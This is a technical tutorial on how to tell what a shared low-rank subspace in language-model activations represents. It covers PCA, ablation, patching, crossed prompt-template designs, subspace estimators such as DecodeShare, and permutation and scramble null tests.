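# How to tell what a shared low-rank subspace in a language model's activations represents

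## The question and the four explanations

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. It has a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for each token. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how such networks produce their outputs, treat these lists as points in a space of several thousand dimensions and look for structure there. One structure they report is a shared low-rank subspace, which is a small set of directions that accounts for much of the model's internal activity across several different tasks.

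Lee and Vijayan (2026) give a typical figure in *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems*. They ran six open models on short prompts, each with five worked examples and one open query, for six tasks such as finding antonyms, naming capitals and translating English words into French. Thirty directions accounted for 40 to 90 percent of the variation in a space of roughly 5,000 dimensions. They computed the directions separately for each task, so the figure shows that each task occupies few dimensions, but not whether the tasks occupy the same ones. In *DECODESHARE*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled their tasks before looking for directions. At layer 10 of Llama-2-7B, where activations have 4,096 dimensions, they obtained a 32-dimensional subspace common to a mix of arithmetic, commonsense and knowledge questions.

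Such a finding has at least four explanations. The tasks may all use one compact variable. They may depend on the same general machinery, which any text processing requires and which often takes up more dimensions. Each task may also add structure of its own, so that a subspace fitted to all of them is partly a collection of separate pieces. Or the prompts may simply share words and layout. (A separate claim concerns weights, the fixed parameters that training produces: Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, analysed over 1,200 trained models and argue that the weights of models with the same architecture share a low-rank subspace. That is a statement about many models, and it does not settle what one model computes on a given prompt.)

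### Activations, subspaces and interventions

An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer and one token position. Most studies of shared subspaces use activations from the residual stream, the running sum that each layer takes as input and adds its output to. A subspace is the set of all linear combinations of some directions in the space of possible activations, and its rank is the number of independent directions among them. In three dimensions, a line through the origin has rank 1 and a plane through the origin has rank 2.

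Projection replaces an activation with the nearest point in a subspace. For example, projecting (3, 4, 12) onto the plane of the first two axes gives (3, 4, 0). In general, the projection of an activation h is UUᵀh, where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. Researchers usually project around a mean activation μ. In *Logical subspace in LLMs*, Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026) keep only μ + UUᵀ(h − μ).

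Principal component analysis (PCA) is the usual way to choose the directions. It takes a large collection of activations, subtracts their mean and finds the direction along which they vary most. Each further direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones and captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. The reconstruction share is the fraction of activation variance that remains after projecting the activations onto the chosen subspace. To compute it, we divide the summed squared distances between the activations and their projections by the summed squared distances between the activations and their mean, then subtract the result from one. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes PCA as fast and stable, but notes that much of the information of interest depends on context in ways that variance cannot capture, and that PCA forces its directions to be perpendicular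 even where the underlying features correlate.

PCA only describes activations. To find out what the activations do, researchers change them partway through a run and let the remaining layers compute as usual.

Ablation replaces the part of an activation that lies in a subspace with zero or with its mean, and this choice can decide the result. Many models have "massive activations", a handful of values that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that setting these values to zero raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) to infinity in one model and to 5,729 in another. Setting them to their mean gave 5.47 and 4.88, which are ordinary values. The models' predictions therefore depend on the usual level of these activations, but hardly on how they vary between inputs. Setting a component to its mean tests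 whether a model depends on its variation, whereas setting it to zero also tests whether the model depends on its usual level.

Interchange, also called patching, replaces part of an activation in one run with the same part from a run on another input, the donor. For a subspace, the new activation is h − UUᵀh + UUᵀh′, where h′ comes from the donor. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) apply this to whole components of a model. One example pairs a clean prompt that has a clear pattern (hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?) with a scrambled one (house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?). They copy a component's average activation from clean runs into the scrambled run and measure how much the probability of "dirty" rises. Like ablation, interchange can show that a model needs a subspace, but it can also show which answer a particular value in the subspace leads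 to.

### An activation as a sum

The four explanations are easier to keep apart if one writes an activation as a sum of six terms:

h = μ + s + g + r + w + ε

The mean μ is the same for every prompt, so it can't be used to tell one answer from another. A model may still depend on it heavily, as it does on massive activations.

The compact shared variable s varies with some quantity that several tasks need, and a given value of that quantity produces the same s in every task. It has few dimensions, though it may trace a curve within them. Changing s changes the output to the answer that fits the new value. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) offer a candidate in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*. They gave Llama-3-8B prompts whose examples illustrated a factual relation, and corrupted versions that broke it. Copying a subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions (out of 4,096)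 from the clean run into the corrupted one restored 78.8 percent of the lost accuracy, and copying the complementary subspace restored none. When they copied in the part belonging to a different relation, answers moved toward that relation. These results are good evidence for a compact variable but weaker evidence for a shared one, because subspaces of equal rank from other tasks were largely ineffective.

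Shared infrastructure, g, varies with the stage and circumstances of processing, such as the position in the text or whether the model is reading a prompt or producing an answer. Many tasks fail when g is missing, but replacing it with the g of another normal run leaves the answer unchanged, because g does not carry the variable that distinguishes one answer from another. Some of Shao and colleagues' evidence fits this description. Removing their 32-dimensional subspace lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 44.1 to 28.5 percent. In another test, on algebra word problems, they replaced the removed part with a recording from a different question that the model had answered correctly, sometimes from another task. This rescued the lost answers about as often as a recording from the same question did. If the subspace had held the particular answer, a recording from a different question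 should often have led the model to a wrong answer.

The task-specific residual r varies with, or drives, only one task, and changing it changes the answers on that task alone. Kean and Boix-Adsera looked for the smallest subspace that preserves a model's judgments on whether a one-step logical inference is valid. They found a rank-2 subspace at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B and a rank-1 subspace at layer 21 of Gemma-4-12B. Ablating the subspace reduced accuracy on logic to about chance but largely spared factual questions, working memory and multiplication. A very small rank is therefore not evidence that other tasks depend on the subspace.

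The wording term w varies with the prompt's words, template, answer format and token positions. Apparent sharing that comes from w is a lexical artifact. Changing w affects the form of the output more than its content, as some results from Opiełka and colleagues show. They studied function vectors, which are sums of the outputs of a few attention heads (the parts of a model that move information between tokens). These vectors push a model toward a task, such as giving antonyms. Function vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. Adding the vector from French antonym prompts to an English run made French antonyms more likely. In one example, the vector from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 percentage points.

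Finally, the noise ε is variation that follows nothing in the design of the prompts and leaves the answers unchanged on average.

The sum is a convenience for analysis, and a model need not keep its terms separate. Two terms can use the same directions. The same quantity can also fall under different terms in different experiments. For example, a digit's position in a prompt can count as wording in one experiment and as part of the arithmetic computation in another. A subspace found by PCA may well contain several terms, and the 32-dimensional subspace that Shao and colleagues found probably does. They split it into 3 dimensions tied to the readout of tokens and a core of 29. Removing the core lowered accuracy by 16.8 points, while removing the other 3 dimensions did not lower it. Using the core, simple classifiers could detect digits very well, and equation symbols and reasoning markers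 moderately well. At a later layer, the shared directions aligned with newlines and with the stock phrases that frame an answer. Some of these features look like computation and some like layout, so it is useful to ask which terms a subspace contains and in what proportion.

### Why the reconstruction share cannot decide

Suppose activations have only two coordinates, a and b. On every task, a is +7 or −7 equally often, and b is independently +1 or −1 equally often. The variance is 49 along a and 1 along b, so PCA picks a as its first direction, with a reconstruction share of 49/50, or 98 percent. The later layers then turn the activation into a yes-or-no answer by one of three rules.

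| Rule in the later layers | Ablation: set a to its mean, 0 | Interchange: take a from another input |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" if b is positive | No answer changes | No answer changes |
| "Yes" if a is positive | Accuracy falls to chance | The answer becomes the donor's |
| "Yes" if b is positive, provided a is far from 0; otherwise a guess | Accuracy falls to chance | No answer changes |

Under the top rule, *a* holds 98 percent of the variance but has no effect on the output. It might be a trace of which template the prompt used. Under the middle rule, *a* is a compact variable, and under the bottom rule it is infrastructure. The reconstruction share is 98 percent under all three rules because it depends only on how the activations vary, not on what in the prompt causes the variation or how later layers use it.

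Real models can be about as lopsided as this example. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that in the middle layers of ten models, massive activations put 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance on a single principal component. One of their reconstructions, for Qwen-2.5-7B, explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but missed 33 percent of the variance outside that component. Small shares of the variance can also be misleading. In *Alignment is Localized* (2025), four components with about 15 percent of the variance reproduced nearly all of the causal effect under study.

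### What each explanation predicts

Four changes help tell the explanations apart: rewriting the prompts while keeping the task fixed, applying the subspace to a task that wasn't used to estimate it, ablating the subspace, and replacing the activations' component in the subspace with the component from a run on another input. For the replacement, the two inputs should have different correct answers, because otherwise a transferred answer could not be detected.

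| Explanation | New wording | New task | Ablation | Interchange from another input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact shared variable | Same subspace, same coordinates for the same value | Subspace already fits, if the task needs the variable | Tasks that need the variable fail; other abilities survive | Answer changes to the one that fits the donor's value, across tasks as well |
| Shared infrastructure | Subspace largely stays | Subspace fits even when the task has no variable in common with the others | Broad damage, often including ordinary text prediction | Answer stays, if the donor run was normal |
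| Task-specific structure | Subspace stays for its own task | Subspace misses what the task needs; rank grows with every task added | Only the task that owns the removed part fails | Answer changes within that task; no orderly change across tasks |
| Lexical artifact | Subspace shifts or its reconstruction share drops | Subspace fits if the template is the same and fails if it is not | Little effect on content; format may suffer | Format or language of the donor appears, without its answer |

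No single column is enough to tell the explanations apart. If an ablation harms several tasks, the subspace could be a compact variable or infrastructure, and only an interchange can distinguish the two. If an interchange leaves the answer unchanged, the explanation could be infrastructure or wording, which can be distinguished by how an ablation affects accuracy.

Stability under new wording is evidence against a lexical artifact, but it doesn't help decide among the other three explanations. *Concept-Based Dictionary Learning for Inference-Time Safety in Vision Language Action Models* (2026), a study of models that control robots, includes a test of this kind. Directions learned for one concept from different families of templates were much more alike than directions for different concepts. But a stable direction may not be the one that produces the behavior. Opiełka and colleagues ranked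 attention heads once by their causal effect on the answer and once by how consistently they encoded a concept across formats. In each of the four models, the top 20 heads on the two lists had between zero and four in common. The predictions in a row of the table therefore have to hold for the same subspace, rather than one subspace surviving rewording and another driving the output.

The tests also depend on one another, so they have to be done in order. Prompt design comes first, because if wording and task always change together, no later analysis can separate them. Next, the researcher estimates the subspace, checks that the sharing exceeds chance, and measures the subspace's dimension. Ablation and interchange follow, with control subspaces of the same size and a check for effects created by the intervention itself. It then makes sense to test whether the subspace carries the same variable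 in every task, and to sort what remains into general mechanisms and task-specific parts. The researcher chooses between the explanations using the combined pattern of results.

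## Designing prompts that separate wording from task

Researchers usually record a model's activation at the last token of the prompt, because the model computes the start of its answer there. That activation also contains information about the template, the fixed text around the item. In "What is the antonym of hot?", the item is "hot" and the rest is template.

### How a template creates apparent sharing

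Text that is identical in every prompt has little effect on PCA, because it adds roughly the same vector to every activation and PCA subtracts that vector along with the mean. Some measures, such as cosine similarity between raw activations (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones), don't subtract the mean. Suppose the average activations of two tasks share a part of length 10, which comes from the instruction, and each has a separate part of length 1, with all three parts perpendicular. Their cosine similarity is 100/101, or about 0.99, although the tasks have only the instruction in common.

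PCA on pooled tasks mistakes wording for shared task structure when the wording varies in the same way within each task. Suppose half the prompts for each task end in a colon and half in a question mark. The activation at the last token starts out as the vector for that token, so the two endings separate activations along the same direction in every task, and PCA returns that direction as shared. Instruction words can have this effect even when they appear much earlier in the prompt, because attention heads copy information forward. Prompt length can also have this effect, because activations carry information about position.

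Answer formats are harder to detect because they affect the output. If several tasks offer the options A to D, the late layers contain information about which letter comes next. The average activations for four letters differ in at most three dimensions, so unrelated tasks can share a three-dimensional subspace there. Interchanging activations in that subspace would change the answer to the donor's letter, which looks like evidence for a compact shared variable. The researcher can check this by reordering the options so that the donor's letter and the content of the donor's answer correspond to different options.

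### The crossed design

The remedy is to put every task in every template, with several items in each combination. Let hᵢⱼₖ be the activation for task i, template j and item k, where there are I tasks, J templates and K items per combination. Each activation is a sum:

hᵢⱼₖ = μ + tᵢ + wⱼ + xᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼₖ

Here μ is the overall mean, tᵢ is the average for task i minus μ, and wⱼ is the average for template j minus μ. The interaction xᵢⱼ is whatever remains of the average for a task–template combination after subtracting μ, tᵢ and wⱼ. The remainder eᵢⱼₖ is the difference between one activation and the average for its combination. With equal numbers of items, the squared lengths add up, which is the standard result behind two-way analysis of variance:

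Σ‖hᵢⱼₖ − μ‖² = JK Σ‖tᵢ‖² + IK Σ‖wⱼ‖² + K Σ‖xᵢⱼ‖² + Σ‖eᵢⱼₖ‖²

Dividing each term on the right by the left side gives the shares of variance due to task, template, interaction and remainder. Applying the same formula to activations projected onto a subspace gives the shares within that subspace. The task share is somewhat too high in small samples, because the averages contain noise. If σ² is the last term divided by IJ(K − 1), noise adds about (I − 1)σ² to the task term, and the researcher can subtract that amount.

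A large template share suggests a lexical artifact. A large interaction means the model represents a task differently depending on how the prompt words it. A compact shared variable will often appear in the remainder, because its value changes from item to item. Researchers can separate it from noise by using the same items throughout and treating the item as a third factor. For example, "hot" can be used in an antonym task, a translation task and a first-letter task.

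The following made-up averages are for one coordinate of the activations:

| | "The … of X is" | "What is the … of X?" | Task average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 5 | −3 | 1 |
| Past tense | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| Template average | 3 | −3 | 0 |

If the items within each combination have a variance of 1, the total variance is 12. The template accounts for 9 of that, or 75 percent, and the task, the interaction and the remainder account for 1 each.

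If the study had used only statements for antonyms and only questions for the past tense, the averages would be 5 and −3, a difference of 8, whereas the tasks differ by 2 when both templates count equally. With the templates swapped, the averages would be −3 and 1, a difference of −4. Adding items makes each average more precise, but each still estimates the sum of the task, template and interaction terms, and no later analysis can split that sum. If each task has several templates of its own, the study can measure how much a task's activations vary among them, but not how much comes from wording those templates have in common.

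Fully crossing wordings with tasks is sometimes impossible, because an instruction that names the task must differ between tasks. Prompts can instead show the task through examples (hot → cold, big → small, clean →), but the example answers still differ between tasks. For instance, one task may have French answers and another English answers.

### The TriForm benchmark

*Beyond Language* (Yuan and Su, 2026) comes close to a fully crossed design. Its TriForm benchmark has 18 concepts, including modus ponens, greatest common divisors and mental rotation, each presented in six surface forms: English, Chinese and French prose, Python code, mathematical notation, and a structured list of steps. Each combination has three instances with different numbers or entities, for a total of 324 prompts. In the terms above, the concept is the task and the form is the template.

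Yuan and Su recorded last-token activations at every layer of five models with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters. They ranked all pairs of prompts by the distance between their activations and correlated the ranking with a table of which pairs match. Across the five models, the peak correlation was 0.43 to 0.53 when matching meant having the same form, and 0.10 to 0.20 when it meant having the same concept.

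These correlations exaggerate the gap between form and concept, because the design gives them different maximums. In TriForm, 16 percent of pairs have the same form and 5 percent have the same concept. Even if every matching pair were closer together than every other pair, the correlation could reach only about 0.64 for form and 0.39 for concept. The measured correlations were 67 to 82 percent of the maximum for form and 26 to 52 percent for concept.

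A classifier could still identify the concept across forms. Yuan and Su trained it on activations from one form and tested it on another. It was right 33 to 60 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 5.6 percent for guessing. Words that belong to only one form cannot explain this result, but some wording does cross forms. The sample Python prompt for modus ponens defines a function named "modus_ponens", and the structured version cites the rule as "MP". The procedure also held out forms but not instances, so numbers and symbols that recur across forms could have helped the classifier.

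### What averaging over forms does

Because form dominates the activations, PCA on individual prompts mostly finds directions of form. Yuan and Su instead averaged each concept's 18 activations over forms and instances, and ran PCA on the 18 averages. Every form contributes equally to every average, so the form term wⱼ cancels. In the resulting 10-dimensional subspace, the correlation with concept rose to 0.32–0.37 and the correlation with form fell to 0.01–0.12. The low values for form are informative, since individual activations could still have differed by form along these directions. (Yuan and Su also patched this subspace between forms, a test that depends heavily on its controls.)

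The values for concept are near their maximum of 0.39 partly because Yuan and Su used the same concepts to find the subspace and to evaluate it. In three models, they also left nine of the 18 concepts out of the PCA, and the correlation among those nine was 0.28 to 0.33. The maximum for those nine is about 0.53, higher than 0.39 because a larger share of the pairs match.

Averaging over forms can also make separate representations look like one shared variable. Suppose a model represents two concepts as (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in English, and as (0, 1) and (0, −1) in Python. The two forms use perpendicular directions, so a classifier trained on English couldn't tell the concepts apart in Python. The concepts' averages over the two forms are (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), so the first principal component of the averages is the diagonal. Projected onto it, the first concept has the coordinate 0.71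 in both forms and the second has −0.71.

Yuan and Su's classifier worked across forms before any averaging, so separate codes can't fully explain their result. One can check the subspace directly by computing the averages without one form and then testing on that form. In the example, PCA on English alone gives the first axis, and every Python activation has coordinate 0 on that axis.

### When each task has its own wording

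*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compares function vectors drawn from differently worded prompts for the same task. Each function vector is the average activation after correct examples minus the average after incorrect ones. Nadaf extracted a vector with one template, added it to the activations on prompts with another, and measured how often the model then performed the task. Twelve tasks with eight templates each give 672 ordered pairs of templates per model, or 4,032 across six models.

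In a preliminary study with three tasks, the correlation between two vectors' similarity and accuracy after transfer was −0.57, which suggested that more similar vectors transferred worse. In a larger study with 12 tasks, the correlation ranged from −0.20 to +0.13 across the models and was 0.01 in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. Nadaf attributes the earlier figure to differences between the three tasks, one of which had worked while the other two had mostly failed. In the larger study, task identity explained 40 to 59 percent of the variance in accuracy, and similarity added at most 1.1 percentage points.

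A large number of prompt pairs can hide how few tasks a study covers. For one Mistral model, Nadaf reports a correlation of −0.20 with a p-value of about 10⁻⁹⁶. But the comparisons reuse the same 12 tasks and their templates, so they are far from independent, and the sample size for a claim about tasks in general is closer to 12.

Nadaf gave each task in this study its own templates because the preliminary study had used common ones, which can make different tasks look alike. The drawback is that nearly every template names its task, as in "antonym(X) =" and "What is the antonym of X?", so the effect of the name can't be separated from the effect of the task. The effect of template style can be, because every task has plain statements, symbolic expressions, questions and formal phrasings. Transfer was about as good between styles as within them (0.428 against 0.417 in the base Llama model),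 with no significant difference in any of the six models. The sentence frame therefore seems to matter little, but the influence of the task's name remains unknown. One past-tense template, "Yesterday I X, so I", elicits the task without naming it. Templates of that kind for every task would help show how much the name matters.

### Paraphrases

Crossing templates helps little if the templates are nearly the same. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) checked whether a subspace that separates correct from incorrect answers responds to style instead. They took one correct and one incorrect answer to each of 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. They wrote each answer in five versions that differed only in their opening words: on its own, and after "The answer is:", "To be precise,", "In other words," and "Simply put,". In the subspace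 for Qwen2-7B, the variance between correct and incorrect answers was 4,223.64, which is 17.4 times the variance among the five versions of an answer (242.80).

The five versions leave most of the wording unchanged. They all keep the answer's words, including the last token, where Cho and colleagues recorded the activation. None changes the word order, the language or the answer format. A correct and an incorrect answer differ in wording as well as truth, so the 4,223.64 includes some effect of wording. Cho and colleagues had also chosen the subspace for its covariance with correctness, which favors a high ratio.

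In a stronger test, they trained a classifier on the original answers and tested it on reworded answers to other questions. It ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 92.6 percent of the time, compared with 99.8 percent on its training data. The new questions probably account for most of that drop, since Qwen2-7B reached 94 percent on unseen questions in their original wording. But when Cho and colleagues trained classifiers on TruthfulQA alone and applied them to three other sets of questions, the average score was between 39 and 66 percent in eight models, where chance is 50. Those sets differ from TruthfulQA in both topic and format, so the low scores can't be attributed to wording alone. They do show that if a classifier still works after a few introductory phrases are added, that is weak evidence that it will work after larger changes.

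Paraphrases can also have a structure of their own. In *Controlled Paraphrase Geometry in Sentence Embedding Space*, Bedratyuk (2026) generated sentences by filling slots in fixed templates and computed one vector for each sentence. Curved surfaces fit the resulting clouds of vectors better than flat ones. If a language model's activations behave similarly, subtracting each template's average removes only part of the effect of wording.

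### Changing one token

A minimal pair consists of two prompts that differ in a single token, so length, position and format stay the same. Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, made sets of ten such prompts from arithmetic word problems by changing one digit. In other sets, the problem included an irrelevant sentence about benches in a park, and the prompts differed either in the number of benches or in their color. After subtracting the average of each set, only the effect of the changed token remains. Shalev Merin then trained a classifier to identify the changed token and tested it on other problems. These are the results at the last prompt token in Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs its layers several times:

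| Token that changes | Accuracy on other problems (chance: 10%) | Spread within a set, relative to the spread between problems |
|---|---|---|
| Digit that the problem needs | 92–97% | 5–7% |
| Digit in the irrelevant sentence | 96–100% | 3–6% |
| Color word in the irrelevant sentence | 99–100% | 4–6% |

The color-word swap makes it doubtful that the result for digits is evidence of a numerical variable shared by many problems, because a color irrelevant to the problem leaves a trace of about the same size. A classifier trained on the digits that the problems needed also identified the irrelevant digits 78 to 97 percent of the time, yet changing the irrelevant number altered the first token of the answer in at most 2.6 percent of the sets. The model evidently carries a general record of which tokens appeared, in the same form across problems, so a shared code that transfers to new problems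 can still be a lexical artifact.

These traces are easy to miss. A classifier given one prompt at a time, without the subtraction, identified the needed digit in only 15 to 23 percent of cases. So being unable to read a template word from the activations is weak evidence that the word has no effect on them.

### Word-like representations that are not artifacts

A component that resembles a word may still represent the task, so not every such component should be discarded. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads whose outputs correspond to words describing the task. They multiplied each head's output by the matrix that converts the model's final activations into token scores, and read off the ten highest-scoring tokens. On antonym prompts, the top tokens for some heads included "opposite" and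 "reverse". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one head's top tokens included words for "cities" both on "The capital city of Japan is" and on a prompt with only the examples England: London and Korea: Seoul. The second prompt doesn't contain the word "city", so the head can't have copied it from there.

Yang and colleagues call these lexical task heads. For the average task, 73 percent of them were common to prompts with instructions and prompts with examples. The criterion was lenient, since a head qualified if one of the ten tokens matched a list of words for the task in at least 10 percent of the prompts of a given style. The causal evidence is more convincing. Yang and colleagues recorded the heads' average outputs on instruction prompts or on example prompts, scaled them, and inserted them into a bare prompt such as "Japan:". Both sources raised accuracy by similar amounts. Outputs from a related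 task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect, even though related tasks use many of the same heads. Across the 17 tasks, the effect ranged from 10 to 90 percent of task performance.

These heads represent the meaning of the task in a form that happens to resemble vocabulary. In the sum from the previous section, they belong with the parts that drive the answer, not with the wording term w. Opiełka and colleagues' function vectors did depend on the prompt format, so a model may well contain both kinds of task representation. We can't tell whether a component is a lexical artifact from whether it translates into readable words.

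### A procedure

1. Cross tasks with templates, using the same items wherever possible. The templates should differ in their final token, their length and their answer format, and at least some should leave the task unnamed. Report the four shares of variance, both for the full activations and within the candidate subspace.

2. Estimate the subspace without one template, test it on that template, and repeat for each of the others. Hold out items at the same time, so that recurring words or numbers can't carry the result. Report the worst template as well as the average, because a subspace that fails on one format may still have a good average.

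3. Add paraphrases that change the words nearest the recording position. Minimal pairs are useful here too: swap a word that matters to the task in one set and an irrelevant word in another, and compare the sizes of the two effects.

4. Shuffle the task labels within each template and repeat the whole analysis, for example 1,000 times, as Yuan and Su did with their labels. Shuffling within templates keeps the effect of wording intact while breaking its link to the task. If each template belongs to a single task, such a shuffle changes nothing, and the design can't separate the two. Shuffling across templates would not solve this, because the true labels could then beat the shuffled ones through wording alone.

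5. Try to predict the same labels from surface features without the model's activations. These include token counts, prompt length, the last token and the position of the item. Cho and colleagues' classifier that used only answer length scored 54 percent, barely above chance, which makes length an unlikely explanation of their result. For a quantity that depends on several inputs, Shalev Merin uses a stricter baseline, a classifier that receives the input digits themselves. In one set of problems, the activations of Ouro-1.4B gave the last digit of an unwritten sum about 21 percentage points more accurately than that baseline did. Only this excess is evidence that the model combined the digits instead of merely copying them.

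## Estimating a shared subspace and testing it against chance

Once the prompts separate wording from task, a researcher can compute a subspace from the activations. Several estimators are available, and they can return different subspaces from the same data because they use different definitions of "shared."

### Five estimators

In the table, Cₜ is the covariance matrix of the activations on task t around that task's mean. The average activation for concept c is m_c, and m is the average of the m_c. The columns of Uₜ are an orthonormal basis for a subspace fitted to task t alone. Each prompt has a vector of labels y, with average ȳ. Each row of Xₜ is one item's centered activation on task t, and Pₜ = Xₜ(XₜᵀXₜ)⁻¹Xₜᵀ.

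| Estimator | What it computes | What ranks high |
|---|---|---|
| PCA on pooled activations | Leading eigenvectors of the average of the Cₜ | Directions with much variance, averaged over tasks |
| PCA on concept means | Leading eigenvectors of Σ(m_c − m)(m_c − m)ᵀ | Directions along which the concepts' averages differ |
| Stacked task subspaces | Leading eigenvectors of ΣUₜUₜᵀ | Directions that lie in many tasks' subspaces |
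| Activation–label covariance | Leading left singular vectors of Σ(h − μ)(y − ȳ)ᵀ | Directions along which activations vary together with the label |
| Generalized canonical correlation | Leading eigenvectors of ΣPₜ, with one score per item | Patterns across items that every task's activations can predict |

Pooled PCA can return a direction that only one task uses. With eight tasks, a direction that has variance 80 in one task and none in the others averages 10, so it outranks a direction with variance 9 in all eight. The researcher therefore has to check each direction's variance in each task.

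PCA on concept means, which Yuan and Su used on TriForm, finds what a concept's prompts have in common across surface forms. It ranks directions by how much the concept means differ along them, so it doesn't pick out what different concepts share. With 18 concepts, it can return at most 17 directions.

Stacking gives every task the same weight, however large its activations are. A direction's eigenvalue is at most the number of tasks, and equals it only if the direction lies in every task's subspace. But the weakest direction in a task's subspace counts as much as the strongest, so the result depends heavily on the rank chosen for each task. *Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space* (tailcalled, 2024), a blog post on a few days of experiments, stacked the subspaces of 1,291 texts, each with roughly 2,000 or more dimensions out of 4,096. Some sharing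 is unavoidable with subspaces that large, and even the least-used direction belonged to about half of the texts.

The covariance between activations and labels excludes variation unrelated to the label, but the label has to mean the same thing in every task. If correct answers have higher values along a direction in one task and lower values in another, the two covariances cancel. Computing one covariance matrix per task and placing the matrices side by side before the singular value decomposition prevents this. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Same Benchmark, Same Subspace*, use a related estimator to extract the subspace in which a linear classifier identifies the correct answers to a benchmark. They compare these subspaces across benchmarks and across 50 models.

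Generalized canonical correlation needs the same items in every task and overfits badly when there are fewer items than dimensions. With 128 items and 4,096 dimensions, a linear function of the activations can usually reproduce any list of scores exactly, so even random data appear perfectly shared. Reducing each task's activations with PCA first and testing on new items guards against this. Even a genuine result shows only that the tasks' activations contain the same information. The directions that carry it in one task may be perpendicular to those in another.

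### DecodeShare's construction

DecodeShare, a method from Shao and colleagues, combines pooled PCA with a separate check for each task. It uses activations from the tokens a model generates, not from the prompt.

1. Run the model on 128 prompts per task and record the activation at one layer for each generated token. Subsample every task to the size of the smallest, so that tasks with long answers don't dominate.

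2. Subtract each task's own mean: x = h − μₜ.

3. Pool the centered activations and run PCA. Keep the first k directions q₁, …, q_k, where k is the smallest number that retains 95 percent of the variance.

4. Compute the variance of each task's activations along each direction, vₜᵢ = Var(qᵢᵀx), and divide by the task's total over the k directions: rₜᵢ = vₜᵢ / Σⱼvₜⱼ.

5. Keep direction i if rₜᵢ ≥ τ in at least m tasks. The default threshold τ is 0.001, and the strict version of the rule sets m to the number of tasks.

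At layer 10 of Llama-2-7B with eight tasks, k was 2,989, and 109 of those directions passed in all eight tasks. Three other models had between 73 and 124 such directions.

Centering by task removes everything that is constant within a task, including the signal for which task the model is doing and the effect of any text that all the task's prompts contain. Suppose two tasks have their means at (10, 0) and (−10, 0), and within each task the second coordinate is +1 or −1 equally often. If the researcher subtracts only the overall mean, PCA picks the first axis, which has 100/101 of the variance but only separates the tasks. After centering by task, only the second axis varies. A function vector that is the same for every prompt in a task therefore can't appear among DecodeShare's directions. The remaining variation is between prompts and between tokens, and it includes the content of the question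 as well as whether a token is a digit or a line break. If the researcher treats each task as a concept, PCA on concept means uses exactly the part that centering removes, so the two estimators can return perpendicular subspaces without contradicting each other.

The number of shared directions depends strongly on the threshold τ. The average share of a direction is 1/2,989, or 0.00033, so the default τ of 0.001 requires about three times the average in every task. Lowering τ to 0.0001 raised the count from 109 to 2,353, and raising it to 0.01 left a single direction. The shares in a task sum to 1, so at most 1/τ directions can pass in every task, or 1,000 at the default. The shared subspace is therefore small partly because of the threshold. The count is less sensitive to the variance retained in step 3, falling only from 144 to 89 when Shao and colleagues raised the retained variance from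 80 to 99 percent.

The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. With 13 tasks, 35 directions in Llama-2-7B passed in at least eight, but none passed in all 13. Requiring a direction to pass in every task makes the result depend heavily on the least typical task. The 32-dimensional subspace discussed earlier is therefore one of several estimates for the same layer.

### The permutation and scramble nulls

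Some directions might pass in every task by chance, so the count needs a baseline. Shao and colleagues use two baselines, a within-task permutation and an orthogonal scramble. They don't describe the steps, but the usual versions work as follows.

For the permutation, the researcher randomly shuffles each task's k relative variances among the directions, separately for each task, and counts again. If a tenth of the directions pass in each task, a given direction passes in all eight with probability 10⁻⁸, so the expected count is practically zero. For the scramble, the researcher applies a different random rotation to each task's activations and repeats the PCA and the count. A rotation preserves how unequal the variances within a task are, but using a different one for each task removes any tendency for the tasks to share high-variance directions.

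In the eight-task test, none of the 2,000 permutations or 200 scrambles reached the observed count in any of the four models. The p-value is (1 + b)/(1 + B), where B is the number of runs and b is the number that matched or exceeded the observed count. Here b = 0, so p is 0.0005 for the permutation and 0.005 for the scramble. These are the lowest p-values possible with that many runs, so they don't measure how far the observed count lies above the null.

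The scramble can show that a threshold is too permissive. When Shao and colleagues lowered τ to 0.0003, below the average share, and required eight of 13 tasks, they found 670 directions in Llama-3.1-8B and 530 in Falcon-7B. Every scrambled run produced at least as many, giving a p-value of 1.0 for both models.

Both nulls are weak because they remove all agreement between tasks, including the agreement that any two collections of text would show in the same model. Rejecting them rules out the already implausible hypothesis that each task's activations have their own orientation.

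A low p-value also doesn't mean that the method has estimated the directions precisely. Shao and colleagues repeated the estimate with the model sampling its answers at random instead of always choosing the most probable token. All nine settings passed the test, but the new subspaces were on average 57 to 71 degrees from the original ones. Interpreting these angles requires knowing how much of the difference comes from sampling error. A simple check is to fit the subspace on two separate halves of the prompts, with the same settings, and measure the angle between the results.

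### The overlap of random subspaces

Another baseline is the overlap that two subspaces would have if one of them were random. Let the columns of U and V be perpendicular unit vectors that span subspaces of ranks a and b, with a no larger than b. Their overlap is

‖UᵀV‖² / a,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. It is 1 if the smaller subspace lies inside the larger and 0 if the two are perpendicular.

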